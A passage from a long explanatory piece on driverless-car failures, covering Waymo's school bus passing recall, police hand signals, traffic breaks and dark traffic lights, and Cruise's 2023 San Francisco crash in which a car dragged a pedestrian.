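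Waymo hasn't published how the predictions changed. The new method may not have been worse overall. A bus at a stop is usually about to leave, so software that got better at predicting departures could have produced a higher q for every stopped bus, including those with children in front of them.

Engineers call this a software regression, meaning a new version breaks something an older version did correctly. Regressions are hard to catch when they come from two parts that work well separately. A test of the predictions checks whether other road users did what the software expected, and a test of the old feature checks whether the car clears the way for a bus. Neither test would necessarily include a car that must stay stopped for several minutes in front of a school bus.

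A test of the whole system could have found the problem, but it would have needed many encounters with school buses. The true failure rate isn't public, but at an illustrative rate of one failure in 1,000 encounters, the chance that 500 test encounters all go well is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. At the same rate, a fleet that meets thousands of buses a week would produce several failures in the first week. Cruise's collision with the jointed bus in 2023 also followed a new release, by ten weeks.

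The case doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of rarity. The bus was a familiar object in its usual arrangement. Rule ambiguity comes closest, because the software was weighing two rules against each other, but the law ranks them clearly, so the conflict came mostly from the design. A driver may not pass the children to make room for the bus. A fire engine stuck behind the waiting car would create a real conflict, but Waymo didn't report one.

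### Correcting the order

Waymo's monitoring found that on September 22 a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then went on before the stop arm had retracted. The Atlanta event happened on the same date, but neither Waymo nor the regulator has said whether it involved the same car. In October, engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent and found the cause. On October 30, a Waymo safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. Waymo filed the recall on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

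After the fix, the software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the simplified planner, this means raising S above 50, so that the car stays stopped even when q is 1. The fix would still work if a later release changed the predictions again.

But it depends on the car recognizing that the bus's signals are on. If the software puts the probability that they are on at p, the penalty for passing is only p × S, and the car would still drive off if p is 0.05, S is 100 and q is 0.2. Waymo said the November release contained "other enhancements" to the cars' behavior around school buses but did not describe them.

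### Twelve citations and the districts' counts

Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the defect, all from incidents between September 25 and November 14. The school districts counted every illegal pass by a Waymo car, whatever the cause.

The Austin Independent School District put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), staff at the camera company, BusPatrol, filter the footage, and the district's police then decide whether to mail a citation. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025) reports that the district's lawyer listed 19 incidents in a letter to Waymo. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles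 Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 incidents in Austin by mid-January. Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine incidents.

| Count | Who counted | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 citations | Waymo | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | Only those Waymo attributes to the defect |
| 19 incidents | Austin district | August to November 20, 2025 | Every illegal pass recorded |
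| 24 violations | Austin district | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Every illegal pass recorded |
| 9 violations | Atlanta schools | May 2025 to late January 2026 | Every illegal pass recorded |

Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, Waymo's count leaves out at least seven of the district's first 19 incidents. Some of those seven or more may date from August or early September, before most cars had the faulty release. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before Waymo issued that release, although Blad doesn't date the individual violations.

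Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for the Austin district, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all. The defect Waymo described could explain the first behavior, but the cars that didn't stop had a different problem, perhaps a failure to recognize the signals. So the regression probably explains many of the incidents, but not all.

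### What happened after the hotfix

On November 5, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that software updates were in place, but installation began only that day and took 12 more days to reach every car. By the time the district replied on November 20, it had recorded five more violations. Some of the cars may still have had the old software, so these violations don't prove that the hotfix failed. Waymo dated the last of its 12 citations to November 14.

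The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, Topka, an NHTSA official, asked the company whether it had stopped or would stop driving at those hours (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to stop. It told reporters that the fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

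More violations occurred on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12, all at least three weeks after every car had received the hotfix. On December 19 a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child was about to cross the street to a waiting bus.

### Four hours with seven buses

In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and Hafezizadeh supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo described the four-hour session to FOX 7 Austin as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions".

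That description suggests Waymo wanted to get better at recognizing when a bus's lights are flashing. This is difficult because a single camera image can catch a flashing lamp while it is dark. Lamps also differ between manufacturers, and low sun can make an unlit one look bright. The software has to combine several images to tell flashing from glare.

In a parking lot, staff can switch a bus's lights on and off on request, so engineers know whether the lights were on in each image without having to work it out afterwards, as they would with images from the street. Four hours with seven kinds of bus could therefore be more useful than many more hours of ordinary driving, during which the cars might keep encountering the same kind of bus.

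"The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. But the December violations are poor evidence about the value of the data, because the cars on the road then probably hadn't benefited from it yet. The hotfix had taken 18 days from approval to reach the last car, and the December violations all came within about that time after the session. In January, Waymo said it was still "reviewing these learnings".

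The session could not have corrected the fault in the recall, though. A car that recognized the flashing lights perfectly would still have driven off if its software ranked clearing the way above waiting. More examples of stopped school buses might have taught the software that a bus with its stop arm out isn't about to leave, which would have lowered q and hidden the problem. The ranking would still have been wrong, and another release could have exposed the fault again.

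Images of flashing lights could help with the recognition failures that the hotfix did not correct. In the January 12 incident, the car seemed unable to identify the lights with certainty, but a person made the decisive mistake.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. that day, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two through lanes each way and a turn lane, with no median. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

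Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Meanwhile, a fourth vehicle went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while both stop arms were still out, the vehicle behind it followed, and there was no crash.

The hotfix could not have prevented this. The car had correctly stopped and stayed put, and it left because a person told it there was no reason to wait. In the simplified planner, that answer cut p to almost zero, so a high S no longer mattered.

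The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent answered incorrectly. The four vehicles that drove past may have made the scene look normal, or the video may have shown the lights at a misleading moment. One wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. A different design could keep the car waiting while its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, or require a second person to confirm a "No". Some cars would wait behind buses unnecessarily, but an extra minute's wait matters little when the car is empty.

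NHTSA had already told Waymo on December 3, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped school bus. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* gives the deadline as January 20, eight days after the agent gave the wrong answer.

The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23. It is also looking at a January 14 incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reported that the board had added a March 25 incident. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board can recommend changes but can't order them. Its detailed accounts could still show how many incidents began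 with a remote answer, how many with poor recognition and how many with the old ranking problem.

### How often people pass school buses

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street weren't Waymo's. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Blad cites a survey-based estimate from the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services of 42 million illegal passes a year, or about 230,000 on each of 180 school days.

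Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Austin's cameras are the best way to check this, because they record all vehicles. The district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's cars made 24 in the first five months of the school year, a pace of about 45 a year, or 0.6% of the total.

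Whether that is good depends on Waymo's share of the traffic, which isn't public. If the area had a million private cars and 200 robotaxis, each driving ten times as far as a private car, the robotaxis would do about 0.2% of the driving and commit three times their share of the violations. With 600 robotaxis, their violation rate would be about average. Neither case supports Peña's claim for that period, though it may be true now or in cities with fewer violations. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented violations by driverless cars around its buses.

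In another comparison, Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester didn't get a second citation. This is weak evidence that people learn and Waymo's cars don't, because it compares one person, who may meet a stopped bus a few times a month, with an entire fleet. Most drivers wouldn't get a second citation in a semester even if the first had taught them nothing. The fall in the yearly total is better evidence that people learn. Before the cameras, the district counted 10,000 to 12,000 passes a year, and Hafezizadeh credits the decline to fewer repeat offenders.

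Waymo has also stressed that none of the incidents led to a collision. That is what we'd expect even if its cars were as dangerous as human drivers who pass buses. NHTSA counts 36 children whom other vehicles struck and killed near school buses from 2014 to 2023. If people passed buses illegally 42 million times in each of those ten years, there was at most one death per 12 million passes. A few dozen passes without a collision therefore tell us almost nothing about the danger. Waymo's better argument is that the car's sensors and its ability to avoid pedestrians keep working while it passes a bus, which could make its passes less dangerous than those of a distracted person. It has less bearing on a child who runs out from behind the bus, where even an alert car may not have room to stop. (A Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, apparently with no school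 bus nearby.)

### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on the school bus remedy. It covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The same behavior also continued after the official remedy for closed freeway lanes.

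Bot Mutiny, an unsigned blog that cites NHTSA's filing, notes that the agency withheld the total as confidential and listed only eight citations from Austin. This makes it hard to interpret the majority that came after the installation. The district had recorded 19 incidents by November 20, nearly all of which must have happened before the installation ended. If NHTSA counted all 19, a majority after the installation would require about 20 more, but the district and the press have reported only about seven. The agency may know of many passes that never led to a citation, or it may have left out some of the earlier incidents.

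Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, it may have reduced how often they happened. For example, if there were 25 incidents in the nine weeks before November 17 and 30 in the 25 school weeks after it, the weekly number would have fallen from 2.8 to 1.2. The query will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The hotfix may have corrected its intended fault while wrong remote answers and missed signals kept sending cars past buses. In that case Waymo would need a broader remedy, and NHTSA could press for a new or expanded recall.

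The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. Excluding the summer break, that is about 21 school weeks. Austin alone had recorded 24 violations in the first five months of the previous school year, so such a long period without a citation would be almost impossible if the cars still behaved as they had then.

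The record is less convincing as proof that the problem has gone. If the March 25 incident was the only one in the ten weeks up to that date, we'd expect about two more in the next 21 weeks at the same rate, with a 12% chance of none. Citations also miss some incidents, including the first one in Waymo's recall report. Waymo hasn't said which improvements it made after the hotfix, so outsiders can't tell whether the data from the parking lot contributed to them.

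## Police directions and dead traffic lights

Sometimes the usual signals stop applying. A police officer waves traffic through a red light, patrol cars hold back all the traffic on a freeway, or every traffic light in a neighborhood goes dark. Drivers then have to work out what to do from the behavior of the people around them, whereas a driver who knows the written law on school buses only has to notice the flashing lights.

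When a person directs traffic in place of the signals, an automated driving system has three separate problems. It has to tell a "stop" gesture from a "come on" gesture. It has to determine whether the person has authority, since a police officer can overrule a red light and a passer-by can't. It also has to retain the instruction after it loses sight of whoever gave it. In May 2026, a Waymo car crashed even though it had correctly interpreted and followed an officer's gesture.

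### An officer out of sight

On May 8, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. One signaled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

This account comes from AutoSpies, a car-news site that summarized Waymo's recall report, 26E087. The site's conclusion that the car forgot the order is its own interpretation. According to The Straits Times, Waymo said only that the car followed the officer's directions and that something then obstructed the officer. The software may have dropped the instruction once the officer disappeared, much as Uber's software dropped Elaine Herzberg's tracking history whenever it reclassified her. Or it may have kept the instruction but given more weight to the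 clear intersection.

An instruction to stop stays in force until somebody cancels it, and a passing truck doesn't cancel it. The car should have inferred that the officer was still there and still wanted it to wait. Suppose officers hold a line of cars for 40 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it at any moment. If the car can't see the officer for three seconds, the chance that the hold has ended in the meantime is

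1 − e^(−3/40) ≈ 7%.

Waiting would also have caused very little delay. If the officer had waved the car on during those three seconds, they would probably still have been waving when the view cleared.

The car had two other reasons to wait. The traffic blocking its view was crossing in front of it, which suggests that the officer had given the other street its turn and that more vehicles might follow. An officer in the middle of an intersection can also often see traffic that is hidden from a waiting car. The order to stop was therefore evidence about traffic the car couldn't see, and it should have outweighed the car's view of an empty road. A vehicle that emerges 15 meters from the car's path at 25 mph reaches it in 1.3 seconds, which leaves little time to correct a wrong guess.

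A driverless car can't follow a police officer's direction indefinitely. Officers leave when the lights come back on, and a car still obeying an order to stop would block the road. The software has to determine whether an officer has left or is only hidden from view. If the spot where the officer stood is visible and empty, the order has probably lapsed. If a truck blocks the view of that spot, the software can't tell whether the officer is still there.

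Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on November 6. It filed the recall on November 19. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. There is no report of an interim restriction like the one Waymo imposed on the day of the San Antonio flood.

The company says the update improves its cars' response to manual commands from police and other emergency personnel. The car in May had responded to the command correctly and went wrong only afterwards. The company's description could cover remembering an instruction, but it could equally describe an update that mostly improved the reading of gestures.

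### A gap between patrol cars

On the day that update reached the last car, another Waymo car met a different kind of police direction, which Californians call a traffic break. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) was holding back traffic on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco while it cleared debris from the road. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan, 2026) describes the usual form, in which one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass.

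The patrol car slows traffic to create a stretch of empty road. If it starts two miles before the debris and drives at 20 mph, the traffic behind it takes six minutes to reach the debris. The last cars ahead of it, at 65 mph, take less than two. Officers on foot then have about four minutes with no traffic. A car that passes the patrol car can reach them in the middle of that period, when they have reason to think the road is empty.

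The Waymo car reached the stopped traffic near John Daly Boulevard and tried to find a way around it, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. A passenger in the first row of traffic filmed it edging toward an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitating. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Officers moved their cars to close the gap, and the Waymo car went back to waiting with the other traffic. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reported that CHP confirmed several officers had used their cars to block it.

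Hogan writes that the car tried to "blow right by". Potter describes the car in the video as edging and hesitating, which is less dramatic and probably closer to what happened. Richman, in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic*, notes that one widely shared copy is labeled as sped up, so viewers can't judge the car's speed from it.

Waymo hasn't explained the maneuver. One difficulty is that the right response to a police car with its lights on depends on where it is. If it comes up from behind, California drivers must pull over to the right and stop. If it is parked on the shoulder, they should move over a lane or slow down, and pass it. If it is weaving across the lanes ahead or standing in them, they must stay behind it. A system could correctly label a police car and still apply the wrong rule. Passing is the right response to most parked police cars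 on a freeway.

The car may also have arrived too late to see any zigzagging. In that case it met a line of stopped vehicles with an open space beside it, and a planner looking for a clear path would find one there. The closure is a clear example of rule ambiguity, because cars may normally use an open lane, but here the police had closed the road without a sign, a cone or a barrier. The only way to tell was to understand why the patrol cars were there.

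In June, Waymo improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only in possible construction zones, so debris on an open freeway may not have triggered the new behavior. The traffic break was one of two events that California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed back because an officer swerving across the road with lights on "probably isn't looking for a race". He had no rule for the situation, but he could guess what the officer wanted. He could also have copied the other drivers, since the whole front row had stopped. A driverless car's planner could treat that as evidence that the gap ahead wasn't meant to be driven into.

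### Emergency scenes

Police sometimes direct drivers to do things that would normally be very dangerous. On August 30, 2025, a grass fire closed I-280 near Woodside, south of San Francisco, and officers escorted stranded southbound drivers the wrong way back along the freeway to an exit. One of the stranded cars was a Waymo, and an officer had to drive it, according to The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). Any sensible driverless system has a strong rule against driving the wrong way on a freeway, which it would have had to break to follow the officers.

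The opposite mistake is to keep driving as usual. Police1 reports that in December a Waymo car drove through a standoff in Los Angeles while officers were holding a suspect at gunpoint. A human driver would stay away even without a traffic rule requiring it.

San Francisco had complained about such behavior well before these events. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (January 2023) reported complaints about driverless cars that stopped without warning and blocked lanes. Cruise said its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for long periods because they err on the side of caution when unsure of the safest path. Waymo also said its cars stopped for safety reasons, and that such stops were infrequent. But a car stopped at a fire can block an engine or sit on a hose. By August 2023, the city's fire department had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars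 interfered with its work. State regulators voted that month to let Cruise and Waymo carry paying passengers across the city at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

### A city without traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, roughly a third of the city, and traffic lights went out across whole neighborhoods. Waymo's cars stopped at the dead lights, some in the middle of intersections. The stopped cars worsened traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

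In California, a driver who comes to a signal that isn't working must stop, and may then proceed with caution when it's safe. If two vehicles arrive from different streets at the same time, the one on the left yields. In practice, drivers treat the intersection as a four-way stop.

Waymo said in a blog post a few days later that its cars already followed this rule and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car would sometimes request confirmation of its reading of the scene from remote assistance before going on, and that day the requests came in faster than people could answer them. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were. Waymo said it had introduced these checks early in its service and would now adapt them to a larger fleet.

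The figure of 7,000 is good evidence that the cars could cross a dark intersection, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of cars that got stuck. If the explanation is right, most of the trouble came from the cars needing permission for crossings they could already make.

Requiring permission was reasonable on an ordinary day. Suppose the software misreads a working light as dark once in 10,000 approaches, perhaps because of low sun, and a light is really out just as often. A single dark reading is then equally likely to be an error or a real outage, and crossing a working red light by mistake could kill someone. But if the next light also looks dark, the software would have to have made two misreadings, which would happen once in 100 million approaches if they were independent. If an outage covers both lights once in 100,000 approaches, it is a thousand times as likely.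 The two readings may not be independent, since the same low sun could affect both, but a report from another car on another street would settle the matter.

A car that judges each traffic light separately has to repeat the same assessment at every dark intersection during a power outage. Waymo has announced a fix that gives its cars information about outages so that they can cross these intersections more decisively. Only another outage on that scale would test the fix properly.

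Crowded intersections may have held up some cars even without a request. At a working four-way stop, each driver gets a turn, but this breaks down when the streets are full and people push through. A car that waits for a long gap may then wait a very long time. If vehicles cross at random, one every four seconds on average, and none of them yields, the average wait for a gap of T seconds is

(e^(T/4) − T/4 − 1) × 4 seconds.

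A driver who accepts a 6-second gap in traffic waits about 8 seconds, one who insists on 10 seconds waits about 35, and one who insists on 15 waits two and a half minutes. People avoid long waits by inching forward, nodding and waving one another through. Waymo didn't give such waits as a cause, but its cars had to cross the same streets.

A robotaxi fleet can encounter only a few dark traffic lights for months and then thousands in a day. A correlated failure like the one Waymo's cars had behind the towed pickup in Phoenix can then happen across a large part of a city.

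A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society discusses whether a car that stops to wait for help is really driving itself. Under the SAE J3016 standard, a level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help, while a level 3 system may rely on someone to take over. The commentary argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in an active lane as no human driver would, level 3 is arguably the better description.

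According to the commentary, the standard should also set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. That seems right for a power cut, because a car stopped in the middle of an intersection is stable but hardly safe for anyone trying to get past. In late 2024, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation, since disbanded, had already recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies and other contingencies".

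### What recorded examples can teach

Gestures are the easiest of the three problems to learn from recordings. Officers often direct traffic at concerts, ball games and roadworks, so a large fleet can collect many examples even though they are rare per mile. The recordings also show which line of cars moved after each wave, which reveals what most of the gestures meant. The hard part is working out whom a gesture is for. An officer who beckons to the left-turn lane may be facing the car in the lane beside it, and the software needs examples from many angles to tell the difference.

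Software should be able to learn to handle traffic breaks in much the same way. Patrol cars tend to carry them out similarly, and nearly every driver responds by staying behind. Recordings of police cars on the shoulder, in the lanes and coming up from behind would teach the software that a police car's position matters. Collecting enough recordings may take a while, since Waymo had been carrying passengers on freeways for only a year.

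Examples can teach a system to recognize a uniform or a reflective vest, but they can't settle whom it should obey. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person who waves it through a red light isn't a police officer. Recordings of drivers wouldn't show one consistent response, because drivers do sometimes follow a helpful stranger's directions around a broken-down truck. The company has to choose a rule. A sensible one would have the car stop for almost anybody who holds up a hand, since a needless stop usually does little harm, but enter against a red light only for someone who clearly has authority. Pranksters could abuse the car's willingness to stop, though they can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it.

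Extra recordings may not help at all when a planner's memory is too short. Suppose a planner receives only the last five seconds of sensor data. An officer signaled it to stop eight seconds ago, and a truck has hidden the officer for the past six. The planner's input is now the same as if no officer had been there. If 1,000 training scenes have that input, perhaps 990 had no officer and the drivers rightly went. The planner learns to go, and another million recordings in the same proportions would only make it more confident in that choice.

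The fix is to give the software a way to store the instruction, either as a longer history or as an explicit record that this officer has said to wait. Training examples then become useful again, and engineers can easily make them by taking a recording of an officer holding traffic, blanking out the officer for a few seconds and leaving the correct action unchanged. Waymo hasn't published how far back its software's memory reaches, so a short memory is only one possible explanation for the crash in May.

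Hogan also raises a case that recordings can't resolve, in which a police detour may lead traffic, including a robotaxi, onto a freeway where the robotaxi isn't allowed to drive. Since California's ban, this could happen to a Waymo car at any freeway on-ramp in the state.

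## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: the car that moved after the crash

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its lane. It stopped with her underneath, then drove another 20 feet, dragging her. She survived with severe injuries. In Tempe, the operator had taken over before the SUV carried Elaine Herzberg 75 feet, but the Cruise car's software made every decision, including the worst one, 1.8 seconds after the impact.

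Cruise commissioned two reconstructions of the crash and released them together in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, used the car's logs to work out why it behaved as it did, although Cruise blacked out much of the software detail. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two reports and draws harsher conclusions.

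### From the green light to the impact

Shortly before 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car was waiting at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street to cross Market Street. It was in the right-hand of two southbound lanes, with nobody aboard. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver was waiting on its left. When the light turned green, both cars drove straight ahead, and a woman stepped into the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

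The times below are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her, so the negative ones came before it.

| Time | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk and starts across the Cruise car's lane |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves that lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops there because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
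| −1.17 | 17.9 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 meters) ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Its front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | Not given | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 from here on | It moves off again and drags her |
| 5.8 | Not given | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a stop |
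| 8.8 | 0 | It comes to rest |

The car's lidar detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her until after the Nissan hit her.

While she crossed the car's own lane, the software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating. Koopman objects that California law requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else that person's safety demands, and that speeding up toward a person leaves less time to deal with surprises. If the car had set off one second later, it would have been about 8 meters further back when she landed, with more than 14 meters to stop instead of 6.55. It could then have stopped in time without reacting any faster.

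By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planner checked whether either path would conflict with the car's own and found no conflict. According to Exponent, it didn't account for the possibility that the two would hit each other.

Leaving out collisions between other road users makes the calculation much smaller. With 40 road users in view, a planner has 40 predicted paths to compare with its own, but 780 pairs of road users could collide with each other. Path prediction also depends on how each road user is labeled, and no ordinary label describes how a pedestrian moves after a car has thrown her. But braking didn't require a prediction of where she would land. A collision one lane away can throw a person almost anywhere nearby, which is reason enough to brake.

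The pedestrian stayed on the Nissan for 1.7 seconds, first on its hood and then on its roof, while it swerved left over the centerline and back to the right. Within a second, the Cruise car's software could no longer classify or track her consistently. Once she landed in the Cruise car's lane, the software mostly detected only that something occupied the space ahead. It sent its first brake command half a second after she landed, and the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her.

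### Why the software recorded a side impact

When the collision detection system in Cruise's cars found signs of contact, it estimated how badly someone might be hurt and selected a response. It based the estimate partly on the type of object and which side of the car had hit it. The right response to this crash was an emergency stop. But the system had recorded a side impact, so it selected a less drastic "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

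The system used the object's tracked position just before the impact to work out where the contact had happened. At close range, the car's body hides much of the road from its lidar. The woman was lying face down, and only her raised leg, bent toward the next lane, was in the lidar's view. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, although she was in front of it.

Losing the pedestrian's label made no difference at this stage, because the system treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person. Uber's software had no such precaution in 2018, but Cruise's couldn't protect her when the location was wrong.

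Koopman doubts that the pedestrian was fully on the ground when the car reached her. A remote assistance worker recalled seeing her on the car's hood, according to notes taken by a Cruise employee. Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview that worker, so Exponent's version, which is based on the car's video, is probably more reliable.

### Why the car moved again

The car started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped. Cruise had designed the pullover to bring a car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. That is a reasonable goal after a minor scrape, since a car that stays in its lane blocks the street and may be hit from behind. San Francisco officials had also complained for months about Cruise's cars blocking traffic. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design, but neither report confirms it.

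Under the SAE J3016 standard, a minimal risk condition is meant to reduce the risk of a crash, which covers crashes that may still happen but not further harm to a person the car has already hit. When the Cruise car stopped on top of the woman, it was stable, and moving it could only hurt her more. Koopman argues that a car shouldn't move after a collision until it knows where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone who may be under the car.

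Even after the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, the car should have stayed where it was. An outermost lane stop requires the lane nearest the edge of the road, and the car was already in that lane, next to a bike lane separated from traffic by flexible posts. But Cruise's map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the location and searched for another.

The car therefore moved and dragged her only because it was wrong about both where the collision had happened and where the road ended. On the mapping error, Koopman argues that maps will always contain mistakes, so the rest of the system has to cope with them. This one may have done no harm before, since it would usually have made a car drive only a little further than necessary before parking.

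Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona could not have stopped the car from moving. Koopman calculates that they connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. According to Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise's chief operating officer wrote the next morning that the car had moved before they connected. On either account, they would have had time to look if the car had waited about ten seconds.

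The pullover could have continued for 100 feet or a full block, but it ended after 20 feet because the woman's body was impeding the car. Traction control came on 3.8 seconds after the impact, and two seconds later the software registered that the left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the other three. It mistook this for a malfunction and ordered a stop, and never detected that the car was dragging her. According to Luu's notes, the car had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor.

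Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Even from its top speed of 7.7 mph, the car could have stopped in just over one second by braking at a moderate 3 meters per second squared. Koopman notes that Cruise had designed cars in this state to slow down gradually.

### Could Cruise have foreseen it?

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the crash "would never have occurred but for a human hit-and-run driver", but added that this was only part of the story. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called it an extremely rare "edge case" the day after the crash. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too.

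Koopman agrees that the Nissan's driver behaved badly, but he objects that the Cruise car had plenty of information and didn't use it. The car had data on the conflicting paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian, on their collision a few feet away, and on the disappearance of the pedestrian, whom it had been tracking for over half a minute. He thinks it should have treated someone who vanishes from tracking right after a car hits her as still close by. He also says that "no faults" is a narrow finding, because software can do exactly what its designers specified and still be inadequate for the road, which engineers call a functional insufficiency.

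Exponent's figures on the first collision support Koopman better than its conclusions do. It calculated that the car would have missed the woman if it had sent a brake command the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact, which would have required an instant reaction. But Exponent wrote that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car was then about 23 meters from the point where it hit her, and it needed less than 7 meters to stop.

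The comparison with a human driver is closer. Exponent allowed two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a halt. The total is more than the 2.9 seconds available, so Exponent concluded that a driver would probably have hit her. This is slightly too pessimistic, because a car takes longer to cover the same distance when it is braking. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact in two seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before the car would otherwise have reached the woman, and would have stopped just in time. Anyone who took longer than about 2.1 seconds to react would have hit her, though perhaps at a lower speed than the Cruise car did.

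Exponent is probably right that most people couldn't have reacted in time. But companies promote driverless cars partly for their all-round sensors and fast reactions, which should matter most in a case like this. Koopman complains that Exponent keeps shifting its standard, by crediting the car with predictions good enough to let it accelerate toward a pedestrian and then excusing it because a human couldn't have reacted in time either.

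What happened after the impact is much less disputed. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

The crash involved two different kinds of failure. The first collision was an unusual configuration, because the software had classified the woman correctly while she was walking and lost her only when she was tumbling through the air. The car's movement afterward was a failure of post-crash behavior. Cruise staff called the first event an "insane hypothetical", and it was certainly hard to imagine in advance. But to prevent the second, it was enough to anticipate that a person hit by a car might be underneath it, however she got there.

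### The recall

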